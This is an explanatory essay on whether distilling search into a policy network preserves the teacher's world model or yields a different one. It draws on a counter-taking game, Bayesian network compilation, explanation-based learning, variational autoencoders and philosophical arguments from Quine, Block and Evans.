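# Distilling search into a policy network: the same world model with cheaper inference, or a different model?

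## Models, inference and distillation: the question stated

A computer program can play a board game by searching. It tries the legal moves, then the replies to each, and picks the move whose continuations turn out best. Searching is slow, and the program has to start again at every move. Researchers can avoid most of this work during play by training a neural network on the results of many searches until it gives a good move immediately. This training is called distillation. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, relies on it. Developers do much the same with a language model when they train it to give immediately the answers it used to reach by writing out its reasoning.

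The searching program has a model of the game, namely its rules, and a method for drawing conclusions from them. The network produces nearly the same conclusions without the method. Perhaps the network still contains the rules and gets from them to a move with less computation. Or perhaps training has produced a different model, possibly a simpler one, that happens to agree with the old one on the positions that came up. The question may not have a right answer.

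### World models and inference procedures

Keeping knowledge separate from reasoning is an old idea in artificial intelligence. Darwiche, in *Modeling and Reasoning with Bayesian Networks*, traces it to John McCarthy, who proposed in the late 1950s to build programs from two parts: a knowledge base, which holds what we know about the world, and a reasoner, which uses it to answer questions. If the knowledge base held set theory, for example, the reasoner would prove theorems about sets. To switch subjects, one changes only the knowledge base.

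A *world model* is whatever in a system represents how its subject matter works, and an *inference procedure* is the computation that takes a world model and a question and returns an answer. *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning* (Gershman and Goodman, 2014) gives an example small enough to work by hand. An enemy is trying to bribe a hierarchy of officers. The general at the top defects with probability 0.5, and every other officer defects with probability 0.7 if their superior has defected and 0.3 if not. The hierarchy and those three numbers are the world model. If an officer directly under the general has defected, the probability that the general has too is, by Bayes' rule, 0.5 × 0.7 / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.7. Other procedures, such as drawing many random samples, would give about the same number from the same model but take a different amount of computation.

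Write *M* for the world model, *s* for the situation and *I* for the inference procedure. A decision is then

*I*(*M*, *s*),

the output of the procedure when it runs on that model in that situation. Kowalski, in *Algorithm = Logic + Control*, drew a very similar line through algorithms in general. The logic component specifies the knowledge and determines what the algorithm means, while the control component determines how the algorithm uses that knowledge and affects only efficiency. If a programmer swaps in a better control component, the knowledge stays put, because the programmer left it there. Whether anything comparable holds when a network learns from the program's answers is a good part of the dispute.

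### A game with counters

In a simple game, two players take turns removing 1, 2 or 3 counters from a pile, and whoever takes the last one wins. *M* consists entirely of these rules, and *s* is the number of counters left.

*Search* is an inference procedure that tries continuations in the world model and compares where they lead. With two counters on the table, a player can take both and win, or take one and leave the last for the opponent. The worksheet *Game Theory* (2015) draws these choices as a tree for a version of the game in which players take at most two. The tree has four positions: the pile of two, the empty table after a player takes both, the pile of one, and the empty table after each player has taken one.

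A full search from a pile of *n* visits that pile and then everything below each pile that a move can leave. The number of positions it visits is therefore

*T*(*n*) = 1 + *T*(*n*−1) + *T*(*n*−2) + *T*(*n*−3),

where *T*(0) = 1 and terms for negative piles drop out.

| Pile | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positions visited | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 15 | 28 | 52 | 96 | 177 | 326 | 600 |
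| Winning move | none | 1 | 2 | 3 | none | 1 | 2 | 3 | none | 1 | 2 |

The search from 10 counters visits 600 positions and returns the move 2. Each extra counter multiplies the number of positions visited by roughly 1.84. *Notes on Combinatorial Games* (Gupta, 2012) introduces the game with a pile of 21 counters, and the search from there visits 489,396 positions.

None of this work is necessary, as Gupta proves. A player who faces a multiple of 4 loses against good play: whatever number *c* that player takes, the opponent takes 4 − *c* and leaves a smaller multiple of 4, and so on down to the empty table. From any other pile, the winning move is to take the remainder on division by 4, since that leaves the opponent a multiple of 4. Ten divided by 4 leaves 2, so take 2. It is the same move as before, in one step. (On a multiple of 4 the remainder is 0, which is not a legal move. The search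 finds that all three moves lose there, so it hardly matters which one a player picks.)

A stored list falls between the search and the remainder rule. Most of the search's 600 visits are repeats, because there are only 11 different piles from 0 to 10. A program could work out once whether each pile is winning or losing, store the results in a list, and then look up its moves. Up to 10 counters, the search, the list and the rule recommend the same move wherever a winning move exists. At 11, the search visits 1,104 positions and recommends taking 3, and the rule gives the same move, but the list has no entry.

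### Networks and distillation

A *neural network* takes a list of numbers as input and computes its output in layers. Each layer multiplies its input numbers by weights, adds up the products and applies a simple function to the sums. The results become the input of the next layer. One run from the first layer to the last is called a pass. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are close to the desired ones. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) trained a network with two layers of 1,200 units each between input and output to read handwritten digits. The network takes an image and outputs ten probabilities, one per digit.

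A *policy network* maps a situation to probabilities over actions in one pass. For a pile of 10, it might assign 0.9 to taking 2 counters and 0.05 to each of the other moves. A *value network* maps a situation to an estimate of how well it will turn out. For the player to move, it should give a value near 1 for a pile of 10 and near 0 for a pile of 8.

*Distillation* is the training of one network on the outputs of a slower system, the teacher. In the notation above, one adjusts a network *f* until

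*f*(*s*) ≈ *I*(*M*, *s*)

for the situations *s* in the training data. *M* does not occur on the left-hand side. The training compares outputs with outputs, so it neither requires *f* to contain the world model nor prevents it.

In *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) tested the approximation on Hex, a game where each player tries to connect two opposite edges of the board with a chain of stones. Their teacher was a tree search that simulated 10,000 games for every move on a 9×9 board. They trained a policy network to reproduce the share of those simulations that went to each move. After training on 400,000 positions, the network won 87 of 162 games against the teacher without any search of its own. That is about what one would expect between equals, and the network used far less computation per move. But an earlier version, trained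 on the first 100,000 positions and 120 points weaker on the Elo scale of playing strength, failed to predict the search's choice in 47.7% of positions. Some of those misses must be harmless, since two moves can be equally good. The sign ≈ can therefore mean either that the network plays about as well as the teacher or that it chooses the same moves.

Hinton and colleagues introduced the name "distillation" for a different purpose, transferring what a large network had learned to a small one. On the digits, their large network made 67 errors on the test images, and a smaller one trained in the ordinary way made 146. When they also trained the smaller network to match the large one's probabilities, it made 74. The thesis *Distilling Model Knowledge* (2015) extends the word to any transfer of knowledge from a cumbersome model to a convenient one, including cases where "cumbersome" means that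 exact calculation is infeasible. Training a network on a search fits this wider sense better.

Hinton and colleagues thought that people were slow to explore distillation because they identified a network's knowledge with its weights, which makes it hard to see how a model could change form and keep its knowledge. They proposed identifying the knowledge with the learned mapping from inputs to outputs instead. *Active Long Term Memory Networks* (2016) adds that many different weight settings could sustain the same mapping, which is a further reason not to identify knowledge with the weights.

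One of the digit experiments suggests that a student can learn more than the answers it trains on. Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the images they used for distillation. The student then misread 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test set, but only 14 after they corrected its output bias for the digit 3. The teacher's probabilities for images of other digits, which reflected how much a given 2 looked like a 3, had evidently carried enough information about threes. However, the teacher was a one-pass network, so this experiment did not involve distilling search.

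Machine-learning researchers usually call the network itself a "model" and running it "inference", as Hinton and colleagues do, which can cause confusion here. In that vocabulary, the student is a new model because it is a different network, and its inference takes less computation because it is smaller. This is true, but it doesn't establish what the network represents about the game. A world model in the sense defined above is at most a part of a network.

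### Paying for inference in advance

The general strategy is called *amortised inference*. Training produces a function that can answer many later questions without working each one out from scratch. *Learning Stochastic Inverses* (Stuhlmüller, Taylor and Goodman, 2013) described it as doing computation upfront so that a wide range of queries can be answered quickly afterwards. Gershman and Goodman illustrate the idea with a well-known blotchy photograph of a dalmatian. Most people struggle to make out anything in it at first, but once they have found the dog they recognise it immediately on every later viewing, so presumably they are not repeating the original work.

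A trained network can be much faster than optimising from scratch. Amos (2022), in *Tutorial on amortized optimization*, reports a case in which a trained network solved a batch of 1,024 optimisation problems in 0.4 milliseconds, where solving them from scratch to the same quality took 8 seconds. Usually, though, some accuracy is lost. Marino, Yue and Mandt (2018), in *Iterative Amortized Inference*, use the term "amortization gap" for how far a direct learned mapping falls short of full optimisation.

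Forms of amortisation treat the world model quite differently, and that difference matters more for the present question than speed does. In the officer example, Gershman and Goodman have in mind a reasoner that stores the answer to one query and reuses it inside a harder one. The reasoner can still use the hierarchy and its probabilities for anything the stored answers don't cover. Amos distinguishes *semi-amortised* methods, which still use the objective (the quantity to be minimised or maximised) when answering, from *fully amortised* ones, which never use it after training. Policy networks are normally fully amortised. So is the remainder rule in the counter game, because it gives a move without any check of who wins. A fully amortised network's weights may still encode a good deal about the objective. Amos also makes the distribution of problems part of the definition, so "close to the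 right answer" always means close on the sort of problem that the training covered.

A *chain of thought* is the intermediate reasoning that a language model writes before its answer. For 17 × 24, it might write that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, then answer 408. A *direct answer* is 408 with no reasoning before it. If developers train the model to answer 408 directly, the written steps play roughly the role that search plays in a game program.

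### Three positions

On the *fixed-model reading*, distillation changes only the inference procedure. The network computes *I*′(*M*, *s*), where *M* is the old world model and *I*′ is a procedure that needs less computation. The counter game makes this reading attractive. Players may take up to 3 counters and whoever takes the last one wins, and the remainder rule is a theorem that follows from those rules, so somebody can learn it and stop searching without changing her mind about how the game works.

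That is true, but she also still remembers the rules, whereas a network trained only on piles and moves was never given them. The procedure "divide by 4 and take the remainder" leaves out turns, legal moves and the last counter, and a player could follow it perfectly without knowing what counts as winning. This motivates the *new-model reading*, on which the distilled network holds a different world model from the teacher's, or none.

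There may also be no fact that settles which of them is right. Distillation fixes outputs, and more than one combination of model and procedure can produce the same outputs. At the extreme, if the list of moves counts as the model and looking up an entry counts as the procedure, then every function has a model. Someone who accepts Hinton and colleagues' proposal that knowledge is the mapping might add that once the mapping is settled, there is no further fact to argue about. But training settles the mapping only in part, as the example of the pile of 11 showed.

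The choice affects what we can expect from a network in new situations. Suppose the players reverse the goal, so that whoever takes the last counter loses. Gupta works out that the losing piles are now 1, 5, 9 and so on, and that the right move from 10 is to take 1. A searching program can find this move with the same search after one line of *M* is changed. The remainder rule still says to take 2, which leaves 8, and the opponent wins by taking 3. If a distilled network still contains a usable *M*, we might be able to redirect it without starting over. If it contains only something like the remainder rule, it will probably keep playing for the old goal until someone retrains it.

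The choice of reading also affects what researchers look for inside the network. A researcher who favours the fixed-model reading would search the layers of a counter-playing network for traces of legal moves, alternating turns and the resulting piles. One who favours the other reading would look for the remainder on division by 4, or for a list of memorised piles. If nothing decides between the readings, the two researchers could agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether they had found the old model.

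## Cases in which inference gets cheaper and the model stays the same

The fixed-model reading is correct for some systems. Inference becomes faster, the original model is still there afterwards, and anyone can check that it is. Most of these systems are older than AlphaZero and much easier to inspect. They show what has to be in place before we can say, without guessing, that inference changed and the model did not.

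### Compiling a Bayesian network

A Bayesian network is a graph of variables with a table of probabilities for each one, like the hierarchy of officers in the earlier example. A smaller network has only two variables: whether a patient has a disease, and whether a test comes back positive. One patient in a hundred has the disease. The test is positive for 90% of the people who have it and for 5% of the people who don't. Those three numbers, together with the arrow from disease to test, are the world model. By Bayes' rule, the probability of disease after a positive test is

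0.01 × 0.9 / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.05) = 0.009 / 0.0585 ≈ 0.154.

This is easy with two variables, but with hundreds, starting afresh for every question can be very slow. *Knowledge compilation* means translating the network once into a form that is fast to query. Darwiche (2013), in *A Differential Approach to Inference in Bayesian Networks*, translates it into a polynomial with two kinds of variable, parameters and evidence indicators. The parameters stand for the probabilities in the tables. An evidence indicator is 1 if the value it stands for is compatible with the observations and 0 if it isn't.

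For the disease, let π be the prior probability (0.01), *a* the rate of positive tests among the sick (0.9) and *b* the rate among the healthy (0.05). Let *D* and *D*′ be the switches for disease and no disease, and *T* and *T*′ the switches for a positive and a negative test. The polynomial is then

*F* = *D*·π·(*aT* + (1−*a*)*T*′) + *D*′·(1−π)·(*bT* + (1−*b*)*T*′).

After a positive test, *T* is 1 and *T*′ is 0. Both disease switches stay at 1 because nobody has observed the disease directly. *F* is then 0.0585, the probability of a positive test. Setting *D*′ to 0 reduces *F* to 0.009, and dividing 0.009 by 0.0585 gives 0.154 again. Darwiche gets the 0.009 from the partial derivative of *F* with respect to *D*. This is more convenient in a large network because computing all the first derivatives together takes time proportional only to the size of the polynomial.

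Darwiche proves that the polynomial gives the correct probability for every set of observations and every setting of the parameters. Because the proof covers every parameter setting, the prior can be treated as an input. If the disease spreads and the prior rises to 0.1, the same polynomial gives 0.09 / 0.135 ≈ 0.667 without being recompiled.

The full polynomial doubles in length with each additional yes-or-no variable, so in practice people factor it, as in the formula above. The factored form is an *arithmetic circuit*, which *Learning Arithmetic Circuits* (2012) defines as a graph whose end points are numbers or variables and whose other nodes add or multiply. The circuit can be exponentially smaller than the full polynomial, though some networks still need very large circuits.

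A clinic could prepare for a positive test in faster ways. It could write 0.154 on a card, or it could keep the circuit but permanently fix the prior at 0.01, so that only the switches can still be changed.

| What the clinic prepares | Positive test | Negative test | Positive test after the prior rises to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit with the prior as an input | 0.154 | 0.001 | 0.667 |
| Circuit with the prior fixed at 0.01 | 0.154 | 0.001 | 0.154 |
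| Card with one stored answer | 0.154 | no entry | 0.154 |

The clinic's ability to update its answers depends on what it compiled away. It could repair the circuit with the fixed prior, because it can still find where the prior entered the numbers inside. It could not repair the card from the card alone, because a disease with a prior of 0.02 and a test with a false-positive rate of 0.101 would also have put 0.154 on the card. For that disease, the right answer at the new prior is 0.498.

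Darwiche draws the line in much the same place. Earlier researchers had written polynomials for one fixed set of observations, and he does not count these as compilations of the network, because they can't answer questions about different observations. His own circuits cover nine listed kinds of query. One is how far a parameter would have to move before a conclusion stopped being more probable than its opposite. (In the disease example, a positive test makes the disease more likely than not once the prior exceeds about 0.053.)

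*Evaluating influence diagrams with decision circuits* (2012) extends the method to influence diagrams, which add decisions and their payoffs to a Bayesian network. A compiled circuit can therefore quickly recommend actions, rather than only compute probabilities, and still have its world model as a set of adjustable inputs.

### Rules deduced from a theory

In explanation-based learning, a program gains speed by proving something once and keeping the result. *Explanation-Based Generalization* (Mitchell, Keller and Kedar-Cabelli, 1986) describes a program that starts with a *domain theory*, a set of rules and facts from which it can prove things about its subject. In one example, the theory includes the rule that it is safe to stack one object on another if the lower one isn't fragile or the upper one is lighter. It also includes the rule that weight is volume times density, and a default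 weight of 5 for an end table.

The program receives a single example, a red box of volume 1 and density 0.1 on a blue end table. It first proves that this stack is safe because the box weighs 0.1, which is less than the table's weight of 5. Then it goes back through the proof and finds the general conditions under which each step would still hold. This produces a new rule that an object is safe to stack on an end table if its volume times its density is less than 5. The rule doesn't mention colour because the proof didn't use it. To check the next box, the program needs one multiplication and one comparison.

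The new rule already followed from the theory. Mitchell and colleagues accept that in this sense the program learns nothing truly new, but they think the point is somewhat misleading. Anyone who has heard the rules of chess knows even the optimal strategy in principle, because it follows from the rules, but working out usable strategies is hardly trivial.

The new rule is also narrower than the theory. It doesn't cover a sturdy shelf, and it has the default weight of an end table built into it. If somebody corrected that default from 5 to 3, the rule would still count a box of weight 4 as lighter than the table. The program could deduce a replacement because it still has the theory, but a person who had copied only the rule wouldn't know where the 5 came from.

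Mitchell and colleagues also describe a program by Minton that comes close to distilling search. It learned from winning sequences of moves in games such as Go-Moku, where a player needs five marks in a row. It worked backwards from one such sequence to find a pattern that guarantees a win: three marks with one blank space on one side and two on the other. A player who knows this pattern can skip the search that led to it. Minton's program derived the features that mattered from the definition of a win, whereas a network trained on won positions could only infer them from the examples.

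Soar, a general problem-solving program from the 1980s, learned in this way. Whenever it solved a subgoal, it inferred the general conditions under which it could reuse the solution. Its developers call this *chunking*.

### Learning that adds no knowledge

Dietterich (1986), in *Learning at the Knowledge Level*, distinguished in general terms between getting faster and finding something out. He started from Allen Newell's *knowledge level*, which describes a system by the goals and beliefs that would make its behaviour rational and ignores its internal workings. Under this description, a system that knows certain facts also knows everything that follows from them. *Symbol level learning* improves performance without changing this description. After *knowledge level learning*, the system can settle at least one question that its earlier knowledge did not settle, as well as all the old ones.

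His main example of symbol level learning is LEX, a program for solving integrals. LEX begins with standard operations such as integration by parts and can solve any solvable integral by trying them in every order, given enough time. It then goes through its own search trees, separates the steps that led to solutions from the ones that didn't, and learns when each operation is worth trying. This makes it faster, but it could already solve the same integrals. By contrast, a database that contains "all men are mortal" gains knowledge when a user types in that Homer is a man. Another program, AQ11, gains knowledge by generalizing from a few examples to a rule that they don't imply.

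LEX looks much like distillation, since its training data come from search. But it too infers general rules from examples, so it seems odd to say that it gains no knowledge. For Dietterich, whether it does depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. LEX as a whole gains none, because it includes a problem solver that already implied everything the program later learned. If the system is only the part that learns and the heuristics it produces, it does gain knowledge, but nothing guarantees that its generalisations are right.

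Dietterich applies the same reasoning to a chess grandmaster. In the idealised sense, anyone who knows the rules already knows how to play perfectly, so years of study add no knowledge. He finds this "very unsatisfying" and instead describes the grandmaster as having two parts. One has the rules and could in principle search to the end of the game. The other is a growing store of patterns for recognising good and bad positions, and this part gains knowledge.

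A search program with a policy network attached corresponds to the whole grandmaster. The *raw network*, which is the policy network playing without search, corresponds only to the store of patterns. The two are easy to confuse, but a learned mistake affects them very differently. A bad heuristic in LEX wastes time, but the program doesn't accept a wrong integral because its operations are valid. A raw network that prefers a bad move plays it, because there is no search to overrule it.

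The raw network also doesn't clearly fit the definition of symbol level learning. A player of the counter game who remembers the remainder rule but has forgotten that the last counter wins can infer less than before. This forgetting is not symbol level learning, because the player's knowledge has changed, and Dietterich's definition of knowledge level learning explicitly excludes forgetting. A raw network may be in the same position as this player, depending on what its weights contain.

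### An encoder and its decoder

Compiled circuits and deduced rules are exact. A *variational autoencoder* is approximate, but one can measure its error separately from the model. One of its two neural networks, the decoder, turns a short list of numbers, called the code, into probabilities for the pixels of an image. The decoder and a prior over codes make up the world model, because together they represent how images arise. Inference goes in the opposite direction, from an image to the probabilities of the codes that could have produced it.

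The exact answer is usually too hard to compute. Researchers can approximate it by choosing a simple family of distributions, such as bell curves, and adjusting the settings for each image until the fit is as good as possible. This is slow, so they train the second network, the encoder, to output good settings in one pass.

The decoder is still there afterwards, and one can hold it fixed while measuring what the shortcut costs. Let *p* be the exact distribution over codes for an image, *q*\* the best distribution in the simple family, and *q* the encoder's output. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(*q*‖*p*) is zero if *q* and *p* are identical and positive otherwise. *A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language* (2018) splits the total error as

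KL(*q*‖*p*) = KL(*q*\*‖*p*) + [KL(*q*‖*p*) − KL(*q*\*‖*p*)].

The first term is the *approximation gap*, the error that comes from using only the simple family. The part in brackets is the amortisation gap mentioned earlier, which here is the error the encoder adds.

The disease test gives a toy example. Suppose an inference network can only output probabilities in multiples of 0.1, and it outputs 0.3 for a positive test. The exact answer is 0.154, so the best available output is 0.2. That output's divergence from the exact answer is 0.008, which is the approximation gap. The divergence for 0.3 is 0.068, and the additional 0.060 is the amortisation gap. None of the error comes from the prior or the test rates.

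Cremer and colleagues (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, measured both gaps on three image datasets. On handwritten digits, each gap made up nearly half of the total. The amortisation gap was larger on pictures of clothing and much larger on CIFAR, which contains small colour photographs. Larger encoders reduced the total error, mainly by reducing the amortisation gap. Optimising the encoder's output further for each image at the time of use also reduces this gap, which is possible only because the decoder is still available.

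Researchers normally train the encoder and decoder together, which complicates the fixed-model reading. *Amortized Inference Regularization* (2018) defines the gaps for a fixed decoder, but argues that limiting the encoder's capacity can keep both networks from fitting the training images too closely. According to *Training Variational Autoencoders with Buffered Stochastic Variational Inference* (2019), a large amortisation gap can pull training further from its proper objective of making the observed data as probable as possible. The fixed-model reading is therefore right about a trained decoder that no longer changes, but during joint training, amortised inference helps determine which model is learned.

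### Errors that follow the questions

Dasgupta, Schulz and colleagues (2020) argue in *A theory of learning to infer* that the amortisation gap in human judgement has a pattern and is not just harmless noise. Psychologists had found two opposite errors. In some studies, people underreact to prior probabilities, an error called base-rate neglect. For example, someone told that only one patient in a hundred has a disease still treats a positive test as close to proof. In other studies, people hold on to the prior and underreact to new evidence.

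Dasgupta and colleagues explain both errors with a *recognition model*, a learned function that takes a question and returns probabilities directly. Its capacity is limited, so it becomes accurate on common questions and less accurate on the rest. The theory predicts that the mix of questions determines which error people make. In a new experiment, they changed that mix and could systematically control both kinds of underreaction.

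Suppose a clinician learns only from patients whose prior probability of disease is 0.01, using tests that vary a lot in quality. She can do well by attending to the test and ignoring the prior, which never changes. If she then moves to a region where the prior is 0.1, she will underestimate the risk. A colleague whose patients come from very different risk groups but all take the same weak test would probably learn to attend to the prior and ignore the test.

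These results come from people, and the recognition model is a hypothesis about them, so they are only indirect evidence about networks trained on search. Still, a participant who neglects the base rate has normally just read it. This suggests that when a system ignores a fact in its answer, that isn't enough to show that the fact is missing from its world model, because the fast procedure may be failing to use it.

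### Direct and amortised optimisation

Beren Millidge applied similar ideas to AI systems in general in Conjecture's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, a post from an AI safety company. A *direct optimiser* works out a solution when a problem arrives. His standard example is a program that builds a new search tree for each move. An *amortised optimiser* learns a function from problems to solutions using a set of solved examples, and afterwards it only evaluates that function. One commenter, who found the post's equations confusing, proposed a simpler pair. For a direct optimiser,

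*g*(*x*) = the *y* in *A* that minimises *L*(*y*),

where *A* is the set of available actions and *L* measures how bad each one is in situation *x*. For an amortised optimiser,

*g*(*x*) = *f*(*x*), where training chose *f* to minimise the average loss on a set of examples.

In Amos's terms the second system is fully amortised, since it no longer uses the objective when it answers.

Millidge draws several conclusions from this. With unlimited computation, a direct optimiser finds the best solution, while an amortised one converges on the best prediction of what a solution would look like given its data. A chess program that searches needs only the rules and a lot of computing time, whereas an amortised one needs millions of games. A direct optimiser can also behave in ways unlike anything in its past, but an amortised one's behaviour in unfamiliar situations depends on how well its learned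 function generalises. He thinks real systems can use both methods. AlphaGo, DeepMind's earlier Go program, uses learned networks to guide a search, and people seem to switch between planning and habit.

One good objection in the comments under the post is that the unlimited computation could also generate more examples, rather than only fit a fixed set. If the examples included every outcome a direct optimiser might find, the amortised system would learn to produce those too. This seems right for positions. In the counter game, a long enough list of moves would cover any pile players are likely to use. But if the players reversed the goal, the list would be wrong unless somebody had also generated examples for the reversed game and added the goal to the inputs.

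Another reader thought Millidge was too confident about what direct optimisation requires, because training might produce a network that searches within a single pass. Millidge mentions this possibility but expects it to be difficult for networks with a fixed number of layers and no way to repeat a step. The reader replied that the space of such networks is very large and that nobody really knows what it contains. A third participant pointed out that goal-directed behaviour alone wouldn't show that a network was searching, since learned habits can look the same from outside.

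Readers also questioned Millidge's claim that one can predict how amortised systems will behave in unfamiliar situations. He relied on scaling laws, which relate a network's performance to its size and its training data. As one commenter noted, those laws describe performance on data like the training data, and it isn't clear what they imply about other data.

Another example from the comments also has an objective, a slow procedure and a fast one. Suppose developers have a network that scores a language model's answers. They can generate many answers to each question and keep the one with the highest score, or they can train the language model until its first answer tends to score well. Both methods use the same scoring network but, according to the commenter, research on pushing such scores too far has found that the methods go wrong at different rates. The trained system is therefore not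 just a faster copy of the slow one.

Millidge's distinction concerns what a system does when it receives a query, so it does not by itself settle what the system knows. For example, compiling a circuit takes computation in advance, as amortised optimisation does, but it involves no training on examples, and the circuit is exact even for observations that have never occurred before. The worry about unfamiliar situations applies to functions learned from examples.

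### What a raw policy network lacks

For circuits, deduced rules and encoders alike, the model exists separately from the fast procedure. There is also a proof or a measurement of how well the two agree, and it is clear which questions the procedure is meant to answer.

| Fast procedure | What holds the model | How one knows that the answers agree | Questions covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic circuit | Adjustable parameters in the circuit | Proof | Any observations and any parameter values on the same graph |
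| Deduced rule | The domain theory | Proof of each rule | Cases that meet the rule's conditions |
| Encoder | The decoder and the prior over codes | Measured gap for each image | Which codes could have produced an image |
| Raw policy network | Nothing outside the network | Comparison with the search on sampled positions | Which move to play, in positions like those in training |

A raw policy network has no separate model. If developers keep the search program on another machine, the network and the program together contain the rules, but that is true of any network and any program.

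Distilling search into a policy network only partly meets the requirement of measurable agreement. Developers can run the search on as many positions as they like and compare its moves with the network's, as Anthony and colleagues did for Hex. The encoder, though, is compared with what the model itself implies. That comparison is impossible for most chess positions, because nobody can search from them to the end of the game. Developers can only compare a fast approximation with a slow one, and when the two disagree, the slow one isn't always right.

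The class of questions is the weakest point after the missing model. The network doesn't take the rules or the goal as inputs, so there is no input to adjust when they change, just as the clinic's card has no place for a new prior. Nobody normally writes down which positions the network has to handle, either. The training data determine that, and the boundary can be hard to find.

None of this shows what the network has stored. Unlike the card, which has room for only one number, a network with millions of weights could store the rules as well as the moves. Anyone who believes it does store the rules needs to explain what would count as finding them.

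## What it takes for two systems to embody the same model

To look for the old rules inside a network, researchers need to know what would count as finding them. Philosophers of language have argued for decades over a similar problem, because most people speak their native language fluently but can't state its grammar. In *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, Quine (1970) imagined two systems of English grammar, one old-fashioned and one streamlined, that accept exactly the same sentences. He supposed that boys at one Danish school learn English by the first system, boys at another learn it by the second, and all end up sounding alike. Both systems *fit* what all the boys say, because both describe it correctly. But each system *guides* only the boys who learned it, since in Quine's sense a rule guides someone only if he knows it and can state it.

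Native speakers' speech also fits both systems, but neither system guides the speakers. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* compares them to a cyclist, who doesn't need to know the equations of physics that describe how she gets round a corner.

Noam Chomsky and his followers held an intermediate view, that native speakers implicitly follow one particular grammar even though they can't state it. Quine didn't rule this out, but he wanted to know what the evidence would be. Suppose one grammar divides the sentence ABC into AB and C, and another divides it into A and BC. Looking at more sentences won't help, because both grammars accept the same ones. Asking native speakers won't help either, because we don't yet understand our own question. Quine thought the evidence would have to come from speakers' other dispositions, such as which inferences or transformations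 of a sentence they accept.

The moves of a raw policy network can likewise fit the rules of chess without showing that the rules guide it. At least four criteria could decide whether the network embodies the same model as the search program that trained it:

- The *output criterion*: both systems give the same outputs for the same inputs.
- The *revaluation criterion*: their outputs also change in the same way when the goal, the rules or the question changes.
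- The *causal criterion*: the same causal structure produces the outputs in both.
- The *read-out criterion*: both contain a representation of the model that an observer can read, and their outputs depend on it.

### Three players who agree up to 20

The counter game makes the criteria easier to compare. As before, a player may take 1, 2 or 3 counters, and whoever takes the last one wins. Three hypothetical programs play it. When the number of counters left is a multiple of 4, every move loses, and all three programs take 1.

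The *table player* has a stored move for each pile from 1 to 20 and nothing else. The *remainder player* divides the pile by 4 and takes the remainder, or 1 if there is none. The *look-ahead player* is a circuit that holds two pieces of information about the game. One is the set of allowed moves, {1, 2, 3}. The other is the status of the empty table, which is losing, because the opponent of whoever faces it has just taken the last counter. The circuit works out the status of larger piles with a single rule:

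a pile *n* is winning if some allowed move *c* makes *n* − *c* a losing pile, and losing otherwise.

It applies this rule to piles of 1, 2, 3 and so on, up to the current pile. Then it takes the smallest number of counters that leaves a losing pile, or 1 if no move does. For a pile of 10, it finds that 0, 4 and 8 are losing, so it takes 2, leaving 8.

The three players make the same move on every pile from 1 to 20. At 21, the table player has no entry, while the other two take 1 and leave 20. The look-ahead player can do this only because it can repeat its rule as often as needed. If an engineer had built it as a row of exactly 20 copies of the rule, it would fail at 21 too, but she could repair it by adding another copy, without knowing the right move from 21.

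### Same outputs

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block quotes Michael Dummett's argument for something like the output criterion. Dummett wrote that if a Martian learned to speak a human language, we would be as justified in crediting it with implicit knowledge of the language's theory of meaning as we are with a human speaker, even if its internal mechanisms were entirely different.

Block thinks there is some truth in this. He imagines that humans and Martians trade, watch each other's films and write for each other's journals, until psychologists discover how differently their minds work. Perhaps one species reasons directly with the sentences of its language, while the other first translates them into a logical notation, which simplifies its rules of inference but adds the work of translating. Block says it would be crude chauvinism to conclude that the Martians are not intelligent.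 The same tolerance seems right for chess programs. Two programs that store the board in different formats could surely share a model of chess.

But Block also has the best-known counterexample. He imagines every conversation that two people could type in an hour. There are finitely many, because people can only type so many letters in that time. A very large team of programmers picks out the conversations in which everything the second speaker says makes sense, perhaps by imagining what Block's Aunt Bertha would say, and records them in a machine. When an interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the interrogator replies, the machine searches for conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on.

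In another version, the programmers store one reply to each possible remark in a branching tree. The tree works as a thought experiment but could never be practical, because even if the interrogator had only 1,000 sentences to choose from at each turn, it would need 10³⁰ replies for the tenth turn alone. The machine answers sensibly whatever anyone types, but Block concludes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", since the programmers thought of every reply.

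He defends this with a story about chess. Jones plays two grandmasters at once, with white against one and black against the other, and copies each grandmaster's moves onto the other board. His play is brilliant but shows nothing about his own ability.

Block was writing about intelligence, but his example also applies to world models. The table player matches the look-ahead player on all 20 piles, yet it contains nothing about turns, legal moves or winning. A distilled network is an intermediate case. Unlike Jones, it plays with no expert present, and unlike Block's machine, it can respond to positions that nobody recorded, so we can't assume that its good moves only repeat the teacher's.

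Some philosophers dispute the argument. *Behaviorism and psychologism* argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes, shows that it lacks intelligence. If so, a defender of the output criterion could keep it and require a wider range of outputs. Block himself considers one such behavioural failing, that a machine with old recordings can't discuss this week's news. He replies that an intelligent person might not know the news either, and that the programmers could always update the recordings. The second reply works less well for the table player, because someone has to work out the new entries and the table doesn't help with that.

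### Same responses to a change

The revaluation criterion requires more than agreement in the original game. It is named after the *revaluation test*, in which researchers change the goal or rules after training and check whether the system's choices change to match without retraining.

The philosopher Gareth Evans gave an example that shows why this matters. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020), an essay on his work and the debate it started, quotes Crispin Wright's version. A rat that gets sick from a food avoids it afterwards, and we might casually say that the rat believes the food is poisonous. But the rat can only avoid the food, while a person with this belief can act on it in many ways, depending on her other beliefs and what she wants. She can keep the food away from her family or feed it to them, and she can eat a little more each day to build up resistance or take a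 large dose if she wants to die.

Suppose the rules of the counter game change so that whoever takes the last counter loses. An engineer changes the status of the empty table from losing to winning in the look-ahead player and leaves the other two players alone. From 10, the look-ahead player now takes 1, which is correct. The others still take 2, which loses against good play. They make a losing move from all 15 of the piles up to 20 from which a win exists.

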